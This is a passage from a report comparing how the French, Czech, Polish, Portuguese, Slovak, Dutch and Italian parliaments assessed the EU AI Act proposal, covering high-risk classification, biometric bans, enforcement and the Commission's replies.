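- set insurance premiums;
- evaluate medical treatments or serve medical research;
- form part of health and wellness apps;
- decide where to send the police first.

Some of these categories are vaguer than the entry on courts. A wellness app could be a step counter, and much of the riskier medical software was already high-risk because it was part of a regulated medical device. The rapporteurs justified the request on police dispatch by saying that such systems could be highly discriminatory and that the proposal already covered the dispatch of emergency services. They gave no reasons for the entries on insurance and health.

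The senators also asked that the definition of high risk include "systemic" risks, meaning risks to people as a whole. For example, people who fear that AI is watching them may censor themselves even when nobody has violated their individual rights. On this ground, the senators wanted to add applications that could damage the environment and algorithms that keep people on social networks by promoting disinformation and divisive content. Morin-Desailly told the committee that the latter meant, in short, all social networks. The Act later used "systemic risk" more narrowly, for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

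On general-purpose AI, the senators asked for specific duties because such systems were spreading and carried risks, but did not say what the duties should be. ChatGPT had been released four months earlier. Rapin began the debate by citing an open letter from the previous day, in which Elon Musk and more than a thousand academics and specialists called for a pause of at least six months in developing more powerful systems. Gattolin suspected that Google wanted the time to catch up with its rivals, and André Reichardt opposed a pause because companies and China would ignore it. Morin-Desailly saw the letter as a warning and a reason to write adaptable rules.

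The European Commission promised to examine the requests on Annex III, including systemic risks. It replied that it was working with the Council and the European Parliament on possible rules for general-purpose AI, for example on transparency.

### Biometrics: broad bans and easier rules for the police

The senators wanted to ban emotion recognition, social scoring, systems that categorise people in public spaces, and systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits. The rapporteurs gave ethnic origin and sex as examples of such traits, and targeted advertising as an example of categorisation in public. They wanted every ban on public bodies to apply to companies too, because they thought the danger depends on a system's purpose, not on who uses it.

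In their report, Gattolin and colleagues would have allowed emotion recognition for research and health, but the Senate's opinion and resolution contain no such exceptions. Read literally, both texts would ban a system that helps doctors detect distress in patients who cannot speak.

The senators wanted the ban on live remote biometric identification in public to cover searches of recordings too. The rapporteurs thought the difference did not affect how intrusive a system is, and that searching recordings could even be worse because it lets the police trace people's movements afterwards. In his covering letter, Rapin added that there should be exceptions in specific cases. In the opinion, the senators ask for clearer criteria for the existing exceptions for live identification but propose no exceptions for recordings. This is a serious gap because investigators often begin with recorded video.

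The senators also made several concessions to the police and other security services:

- The law should not apply to defence and national security.
- The rules for the police should preserve their ability to act and keep sensitive operational data confidential.
- The public register of authorities that use high-risk AI should leave out cases where publicity would endanger police work.
- When a system identifies someone, one person should check the result, where the proposal required two.

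The last concession also covered migration, asylum and border control. Jacques Fernique, a Green senator, asked the committee to delete it, along with the paragraph on easier rules for the police. He feared abuses and a double standard in human rights, and considered remote biometric identification in migration an unacceptable risk. Morin-Desailly replied that a second check would double the staff required and that the interior ministry's departments did not think it very effective. The committee kept both paragraphs but rewrote the one on checks, which had only rejected the double check, so that it expressly requires a single one. It also accepted Fernique's request to refer to fundamental rights in general rather than those of Europeans.

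The broad ban and the single check are compatible in principle, because the ban determines when the police may search for someone and the check determines what they may do with a match. The rapporteurs' reasoning makes the combination harder to defend. They wanted to reserve double checks for "very high-risk" applications, yet they considered remote biometric identification dangerous enough to ban in principle. They also argued that the GDPR already forbids decisions based only on automated information. But that rule would guarantee only one human check, and the GDPR does not govern criminal investigations, which fall under a separate EU directive.

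The rapporteurs' positions on emotion recognition conflict more clearly. They listed police emotion detectors among the systems whose high-risk status caused operational difficulties, but the general ban they proposed would have stopped police from using these detectors at all.

The opinion cites a Senate report of 10 May 2022, *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public*, by Marc-Philippe Daubresse, Arnaud de Belenet and Jérôme Durain. Its subtitle describes thirty proposals to avert the risk of a surveillance society. The three senators wrote it for the law committee, which had therefore already studied biometrics when it received the draft resolution on the AI Act and approved the requests on that subject. However, the four rapporteurs did not base individual requests on the report, and they relied mainly on their own hearings when they discussed the police.

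The European Commission took note of the proposed bans. It pointed out that the Council wanted to extend the ban on social scoring to private actors, and that data protection law already barred companies from using some biometric systems. On policing, it promised only that AI would respect fundamental rights. It did not comment on recordings or on the number of human checks.

### Enforcement: outside assessment and an independent Board

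The senators wanted outside bodies to assess AI systems as a general rule. The Bundesrat had made a similar request mainly for cases where serious harm threatened, but the French wording does not limit it to high-risk systems. The rapporteurs did not argue for this in their report or include it in their list of main recommendations. It is also hard to reconcile with another point in the opinion, where the senators criticise assessment before sale as unsuited to AI because companies develop it by moving back and forth between closed testing and the market. The Commission only noted the request.

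The senators paid more attention to where developers get their data. They wanted providers to verify that all data, personal or not, had been obtained lawfully. Gattolin told the committee that stolen data looks exactly like data acquired with consent, and that the intelligence services regularly reported thefts of public data by a major foreign power. The European Commission saw no need for further rules because data protection law already covers the collection of personal data, but this did not answer the senators' request on non-personal data.

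The opinion suggests considering an alert mechanism for people affected by AI. They could report misuse, poor performance or breaches of the law to the regulator, the provider or the organisation using the system, even if they had suffered no direct harm. The rapporteurs had also recommended a right to appeal to an authority or a court, but the committee left it out of the opinion, so people could have reported a problem without any guarantee of a remedy.

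The proposal gave supervisors access to data, documentation and, where necessary, source code, while protecting intellectual property. The senators also wanted the law to make clear that this protection requires supervisors to keep what they learn confidential but does not allow companies to refuse them access.

The senators saw the AI Board as a way to make enforcement consistent, because national authorities had very unequal staff and equipment. They wanted it to include scientists and AI practitioners, to advise on changes to Annex III, and to issue opinions without a request from the Commission. Gattolin said such a Board could reclassify risks on its own initiative, but the opinion would have given it only the right to advise. The Council had already moved in this direction by filling the Board with member state representatives, reducing the Commission to an observer and adding a permanent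 group of experts.

### The National Assembly's opinion of 15 November 2023

Constance Le Grip, a member of Macron's party Renaissance, presented her draft to the National Assembly's European affairs committee when the law was almost finished. The Council and the European Parliament were negotiating in trilogues, three-way meetings that include the Commission, and the next was due on 6 December. According to Le Grip's *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), the two institutions agreed on the law's main principles but still disagreed about the new AI Office's independence and expertise, national security, and police exceptions to the bans. Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right Rassemblement National complained that members had received the draft only 24 hours earlier.

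The adopted text, Le Grip's *Avis politique sur le règlement établissant des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), is far more general than the Senate's. It welcomes the proposal's approach to risk classification, requests no changes to Annex III, and argues that the requirements for selling AI should take account of a company's size. On enforcement, it does not mention outside assessment or rights for affected people. Its most specific request is for a clause setting a date to revise the law, because AI might soon make the rules obsolete.

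The opinion states that security needs justify police use of AI, within limits and under the control of judicial authorities, but it mentions neither facial recognition nor emotion recognition. Manuel Bompard of the left-wing La France Insoumise proposed an amendment to delete the passage on police use. He warned of generalised surveillance, doubted that the technology worked well, and cited concerns from the CNIL and the UN's human rights office. Le Grip answered that the final law would allow live biometric identification only for specific purposes and under judicial control. The committee rejected the amendment.

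He had more success against a passage calling for a "flexible framework" for European companies, which he feared would mean weaker rules. The committee replaced it with a call to support them in accordance with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It rejected his proposal to request a revision of the GDPR's article on employees' data.

General-purpose AI appears in the adopted text only indirectly, in a passage on the challenges generative AI poses for authors and artists. Le Grip was more explicit in her presentation, where she called for any regulation of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, to rest on proven risks. She feared that strict rules so early in the supply chain would prevent a European industry from emerging, and she wanted lighter duties for start-ups than for the technology giants.

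Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December, 24 days after the committee's vote. The Commission européenne (2024) did not reply until 3 April 2024, when it could only point to provisions already in the agreed text, including conditions on police use, support for smaller companies, transparency duties for general-purpose models and regular reviews of the law. The opinion had little time to influence the negotiations and mostly supported their existing direction.

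### The Senate's 2026 resolution on amending the Act

Morin-Desailly returned to the subject in 2026 with Karine Daniel, a Socialist senator. Their *Proposition de résolution européenne* (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026) responded to the Digital Omnibus, including its part on AI. The Senate registered the draft on 13 May, six days after negotiators had settled the AI part, and sent it to the culture committee. It later became a Senate resolution.

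The rapporteurs accepted the delay for high-risk systems because fixed dates would give companies more certainty, but criticised the speed of the negotiations and the lack of an impact assessment. They repeated the 2023 call to ban AI that exploits people's economic or social vulnerabilities, and extended it to personal vulnerabilities and violations of human dignity. They remained concerned about the environment, but now asked the Commission to consider targets for reducing energy use and reporting duties for large AI providers.

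The 2026 draft repeats almost word for word a 2023 principle that effective regulation requires a balance of powers between the Commission and national authorities. Its rapporteurs used this principle to oppose exclusive powers for the AI Office over certain systems, notably some built on general-purpose models. They argued that such powers breached subsidiarity because national authorities could not act even when the Office chose not to. They wanted these authorities to be able to investigate until the Office decided to take over a case.

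The draft does not repeat the requests on emotion recognition, remote biometric identification or outside assessment. The omission is no sign that the senators had abandoned those requests, because the draft cites the 2023 report and resolution and the 2022 report on biometrics, and it responds to a particular set of amendments.

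## The opinions from Czechia, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, the Netherlands and Italy

Parliaments in six more countries considered the AI proposal between June 2021 and April 2022. Most of their texts are far shorter than the German and French ones, and several leave out risk classification, biometrics or enforcement. The Italian committees addressed the widest range of topics. The Commission defended the proposal in detail in response to questions from Dutch senators.

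### Czechia

On 8 June 2021 the European affairs committee of the Czech Chamber of Deputies, with František Kopřiva as rapporteur, backed the proposal and the Czech government's position on it as a whole. The Czech original of the opinion, included in the Council of the European Union's *Cover note* (2021), summarises that position. The government called the proposal ambitious and bold but warned that it must not hold back Czech exporters and technology companies. It also noted that the broad definition of AI could cover ordinary statistical predictions such as linear regression, a complaint the Bundesrat made three months later. The committee did not repeat the point about statistics itself.

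On risk classification, the Czech Chamber of Deputies asked for no changes to Annex III. It wanted a third party, not the manufacturer, to assess the risks of technologies that strongly affect people's lives, and gave school applications and eligibility for social benefits as examples. Annex III already listed both uses, but the proposal let providers check such systems themselves. The committee did not say who the third party should be or how to decide which other technologies qualify.

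The committee did not mention biometrics, but warned more generally that state institutions could misuse surveillance technology. It also warned that the proposal did not deal with "mass corporate surveillance", in which companies collect enough data to create their own scores for people, but it did not propose a ban. The proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities and treated credit scoring as high-risk, so a company that rated its customers for some other purpose could have escaped both rules.

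It also supported strict liability for damage caused by AI, under which victims would not have to prove fault. The burden of proof would lie with the operator, who would have to carry insurance. The AI proposal contained no rules on compensation, so this was a request for a separate law.

Several of these ideas were older than the proposal. In earlier resolutions, the committee had supported strict liability and asked the Commission to draft a law defining areas where AI may not be used. The proposal's list of banned practices partly met that request. The committee had also wanted public bodies to publish their algorithms' training data as open data. It recalled this request in 2021, together with the need to protect citizens' privacy, but did not explain how to publish training data that contains personal information.

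The Czech Senate, the upper house, adopted its resolution on 21 July 2021. The resolution names no rapporteur, only its two signatories, Miloš Vystrčil and Zdeněk Hraba. The Senate also agreed with the government's position, but its warnings were stronger than the deputies'. It wrote that social and credit scoring, real-time remote biometric identification, the prediction of behaviour and automated censorship could restrict human rights and undermine democracy. It thought this applied whether states, companies or individuals used them, and "regardless of justification".

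That phrase, read literally, also covers the cases in which the proposal allowed the police to identify people in real time, such as the search for a missing child. But the senators did not ask for a ban, and they endorsed the position of a government that supported the proposal's aims. The resolution therefore does not make clear whether they wanted to remove the exceptions for the police or only to record their concern.

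On enforcement, the senators asked for clear rights and duties for providers and users, and for thorough public scrutiny of existing and future AI systems. The proposal, by contrast, exempted most high-risk systems already on the market. The senators did not discuss outside assessment, supervisory authorities or the contents of Annex III. They insisted that the rules must not unreasonably restrict research, standard statistical models or cooperation with countries outside the EU, or interfere in the powers of the member states.

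The two chambers broadly agreed. Both supported the government and distrusted scoring and surveillance by companies as much as by the state. They differed in emphasis. Only the deputies asked for third-party assessment and strict liability, and only the senators mentioned biometric identification and the burden on research and statistics.

### Portugal and Slovakia

The Council of the European Union received the Portuguese parliament's opinion on 22 July 2021 and circulated it on 13 August. Its *Cover note* (2021) names no rapporteur. The European Parliament filed the opinion as a contribution, so it was not a formal objection on subsidiarity grounds, although the Portuguese parliament probably still had time to make one.

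The Slovak text is mainly an example of routine scrutiny. On 16 September 2021 the European affairs committee took note of 198 EU documents in one resolution, including fishing agreements, recovery plans and Jamaica's accession to a convention on child abduction. The AI proposal was third on the list. At this meeting the committee was to consider new EU proposals together with the Slovak government's preliminary positions on them. The National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Resolution of the European Affairs Committee* (2021) lists a preliminary position for the machinery proposal and many other items, but not for the AI Act.

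This may explain why the committee asked the parliament's economic affairs committee for its position on the AI proposal. It made only one other such request, about checks on how countries apply the Schengen rules. The committee itself took no view on risk classification, biometrics or enforcement. Its chairwoman, Vladimíra Marcinková, signed the resolution, and the committee authorised her to inform the speaker, other committees and members of the government. The resolution does not address the Commission or name a rapporteur.

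### Poland

The Polish Senate's foreign and EU affairs committee adopted a five-point opinion on 6 October 2021. The opinion names the committee's chair, Bogdan Klich, but no rapporteur. The committee welcomed a single EU framework and the list of banned practices, and raised two concerns.

In urgent cases, the proposal let the police start real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, and seek approval afterwards. The Polish Senate's *Opinion of the Foreign and European Union Affairs Committee* (2021) expressed doubts about this shortcut. It called for limiting and clarifying the cases in which police could use it, and for stronger judicial review. This criticism is much narrower than the Czech senators' warning, because the committee did not question the purposes for which the police could identify people live. It is also easier to turn into law, since a negotiator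 could have met it by amending two paragraphs of Article 5.

The committee's other concern was the environment, and it thought industry's wide use of AI would make a prior environmental check necessary. The English translation does not specify what would be checked, but the Polish original refers to the AI systems themselves. The proposal only encouraged providers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct on sustainability, so a compulsory check would have been a considerable addition. The committee did not say who would carry it out, which systems it would cover or what would happen to a system that failed.

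The opinion does not discuss the high-risk list. Apart from judicial review of live identification, it is also silent on enforcement.

### The Netherlands

Both chambers of the Dutch parliament questioned their own government about the proposal. The House of Representatives' digital affairs committee sent its questions to the state secretary for economic affairs on 10 September 2021 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2021). The Senate's justice and security committee wrote to the minister for legal protection on 28 October (Eerste Kamer, 2021).

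The Senate committee also sent questions from party groups directly to the Commission in a letter from its chair, *Brief van de voorzitter van de vaste commissie voor Justitie en Veiligheid* (Eerste Kamer, 2021). The Labour Party (PvdA) and the Socialist Party (SP) joined another group's questions and asked why the ban on subliminal techniques covered only those that cause direct physical or psychological harm to individuals. The Eerste Kamer (2021) pointed out that AI can have serious consequences for society without directly harming any one person.

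Commissioners Maroš Šefčovič and Thierry Breton, who had also signed the reply to the Bundesrat, answered the chair, Margreet de Boer, on 5 February 2022. The European Commission's reply (2022) is arranged by subject and indicates that the senators were also worried about the risk-based approach, the supervision system, the position of people affected by AI and the difficulty of putting the requirements into practice.

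#### Bans and biometrics

The Commission replied that the ban on subliminal techniques should cover only dangers specific to AI that other laws did not address. It referred to the rules on unfair commercial practices and to the proposed Digital Services Act, which would make large online platforms more transparent about their recommendations. This is only a partial answer, because those laws deal with traders and online services, while the senators had asked about harm to society from any AI system.

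The Commission was more flexible on social scoring. It had limited the ban to public authorities because they have power over citizens and their scoring systems often affect the whole population. But it accepted that the European Parliament and the Council could extend the ban to private actors.

The European Commission defended its rules on biometrics at length, distinguishing live identification from searches of recordings. It said live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from demonstrating, and leaves little time to correct a mistake before someone acts on it. The Commission added that "real-time" also covered short delays, so that police could not avoid the ban by waiting a moment before comparing faces.

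It argued that, outside policing, the GDPR already prohibited biometric identification in principle, including from recordings. For the police, a separate directive required a basis in EU or national law. Several member states had passed such laws for searches of recordings but not for live identification. The AI proposal would not have supplied that legal basis, so a country that wanted its police to use live identification would have had to legislate for it. The final decision therefore lay with national parliaments.

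The Commission also explained why it had not banned emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Emotion recognition can help blind or autistic people, and categorisation can check the age of video gamers or help investigators classify images of child abuse. These examples are a good argument against a total ban, but they do not rule out a ban with exceptions, which the Commission did not consider.

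#### The high-risk list and assessment

The Commission said it had put systems on the high-risk list if their dangers had already materialised or were likely to do so soon. It could quickly add uses within the eight areas of Annex III. If a danger appeared outside those areas, it would have to propose an amendment to the law, which the European Parliament and the Council would then negotiate. The Commission said this limit gave companies legal certainty.

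The Commission defended self-assessment for most Annex III systems as a realistic solution "at this stage", since nobody had checked such systems before they were sold. Supervisors could intervene afterwards and impose heavy penalties, and a public database would help them find the systems. The Commission could also switch to outside assessment later, as it had told the Bundesrat.

The letter is less reliable on biometric systems. In one passage, the Commission writes that all remote biometric identification systems would undergo outside assessment, and in another it limits this to systems used for purposes other than law enforcement. It does not mention in either passage that providers could avoid assessment by a notified body if they fully applied harmonised standards. In response to the senators' concerns about implementation, the Commission said that detailed standards would be ready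 by the time the law entered into force. If so, many providers of biometric systems could have assessed themselves, making the safeguard weaker than the letter suggested.

The Commission relied on existing laws to protect people affected by AI, much as it had in its reply to the Bundesrat six weeks earlier. It expected better documentation to make these laws easier to enforce, because authorities could obtain the information they needed to pursue a case. This would help people whose complaints an authority had taken up, but it did not create a new right to complain.

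### Italy

The Italian Chamber of Deputies' committees on transport and on economic activities approved their joint text on 13 April 2022, after hearings and a report from the government. The Camera dei Deputati's *Documento finale, a norma dell'articolo 127 del Regolamento* (2022) names no rapporteur for either committee. It assesses the proposal favourably, with 14 observations, which are suggestions, and no conditions.

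#### What the EU policies committee added

The Chamber's EU policies committee had given its opinion two weeks earlier, on 29 March. Its rapporteur was Giulia Grillo of the Five Star Movement. The committee had last discussed the proposal on 17 November 2021. The March sitting on the proposal lasted five minutes, in which Grillo presented her draft, nobody asked to speak, and the committee approved the draft (Camera dei Deputati, 2022).

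Grillo's opinion was also favourable and contained four observations. The joint committees took up most of them.

| Observation by the EU policies committee | Treatment in the joint text |
|---|---|
| Give member states a stronger role when the Commission updates the scope of the law | Included, but only for updates to the definition of AI |
| Clarify the bans, especially the terms "subliminal techniques", "exploit vulnerabilities" and "psychological harm" | Left out |
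| Coordinate the law better with other EU rules, such as those on data protection | Included |
| Do the same for planned rules on digital finance and on work through online platforms | Included |

The joint committees narrowed the observation on updates. Grillo's committee had described the Commission's powers to amend the list of AI techniques and to add uses to Annex III, and wanted governments to have more say over the law's scope in general. The joint committees wanted governments to have more say only over changes the Commission made to the definition of AI. They also wanted the Commission to give priority to the effects on each country's industry, which would have made the technical definition partly a matter of national economic interest.

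It is harder to explain why the bans were left out, because providers would have faced the highest fines for breaking rules whose key terms were vague. Grillo's committee had asked for its opinion to be sent to Brussels with the joint text, so the Commission could still have learned of the point.

#### Risk classification

The joint committees focused on the definition of AI and requested no changes to the high-risk list. They suggested defining AI by a system's purpose and its ability to reproduce human skills and behaviour, as well as by the technique behind it. They also questioned whether the law should cover traditional statistical systems and other easily explained models.

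The two suggestions could lead to different results. For example, a simple statistical model that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan could count as AI under the first suggestion, because it does work that a loan officer used to do, but it would fall outside the law under the second. Loan refusals based on the model can still be unfair, even if the bank can explain them.

The committees also doubted that providers could meet the proposal's standards for training data. Article 10 required data for high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. An explanatory recital set a milder standard, that data should be "sufficiently" relevant, representative and free of errors, and complete in view of the system's purpose. The committees supported the aim of preventing discrimination, including on grounds of gender, but noted that bias can also come from how developers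 design a system, so a provider with perfect data could still produce a discriminatory one.

In their introductory remarks, they noted that the proposal excluded AI made solely for military purposes, even though some of these systems could harm fundamental rights as much as the civilian ones it regulated. They did not return to this point in any of the 14 observations.

#### Biometrics

Only one observation deals with biometrics. The proposal let each member state decide whether its police could use real-time remote biometric identification, and for which of the permitted purposes. The committees feared that national rules would diverge and suggested common guidelines for using this discretion.

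The committees did not say whether the guidelines should limit police use or make it easier, and they did not object to the technique itself. Guidelines would have left the decision with national legislators, so they could have reduced the differences between countries only as far as those legislators followed them. The committees did not comment on searches of recordings or on emotion recognition.

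#### Enforcement and support for companies

The committees left open whether a country should create a new authority to supervise AI or give the task to an existing one. Either way, they considered it essential that the authority be independent and have specialist staff, because AI that breaks the rules can violate individual rights. They also urged member states to start preparing early. They did not ask for outside conformity assessment or new rights for affected people.

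The committees' most specific request on responsibility concerned companies that adapt someone else's system. The proposal assigned most duties to the provider and a few to the user, but AI often passes through several firms, and one of them may change it to serve a purpose the original developer never intended. The committees wanted responsibility divided more precisely, according to what each firm had done. The proposal already treated a company as the provider if it changed a system's purpose or modified it substantially, so they were asking for more detail on a principle the Commission had accepted.

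The committees made several other observations aimed at helping companies keep up with competitors in the United States and China. They wanted similar rules across the EU for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under an authority's supervision, so that firms would not face different procedures in each country. They also proposed an ethical code for AI providers, including those with high-risk systems, and a working group to start drafting it while the EU was still negotiating the law. The remaining suggestions, which were largely for the Italian government to carry out, concerned skills and aligning Italy's AI strategy of November 2021 with the future EU rules.
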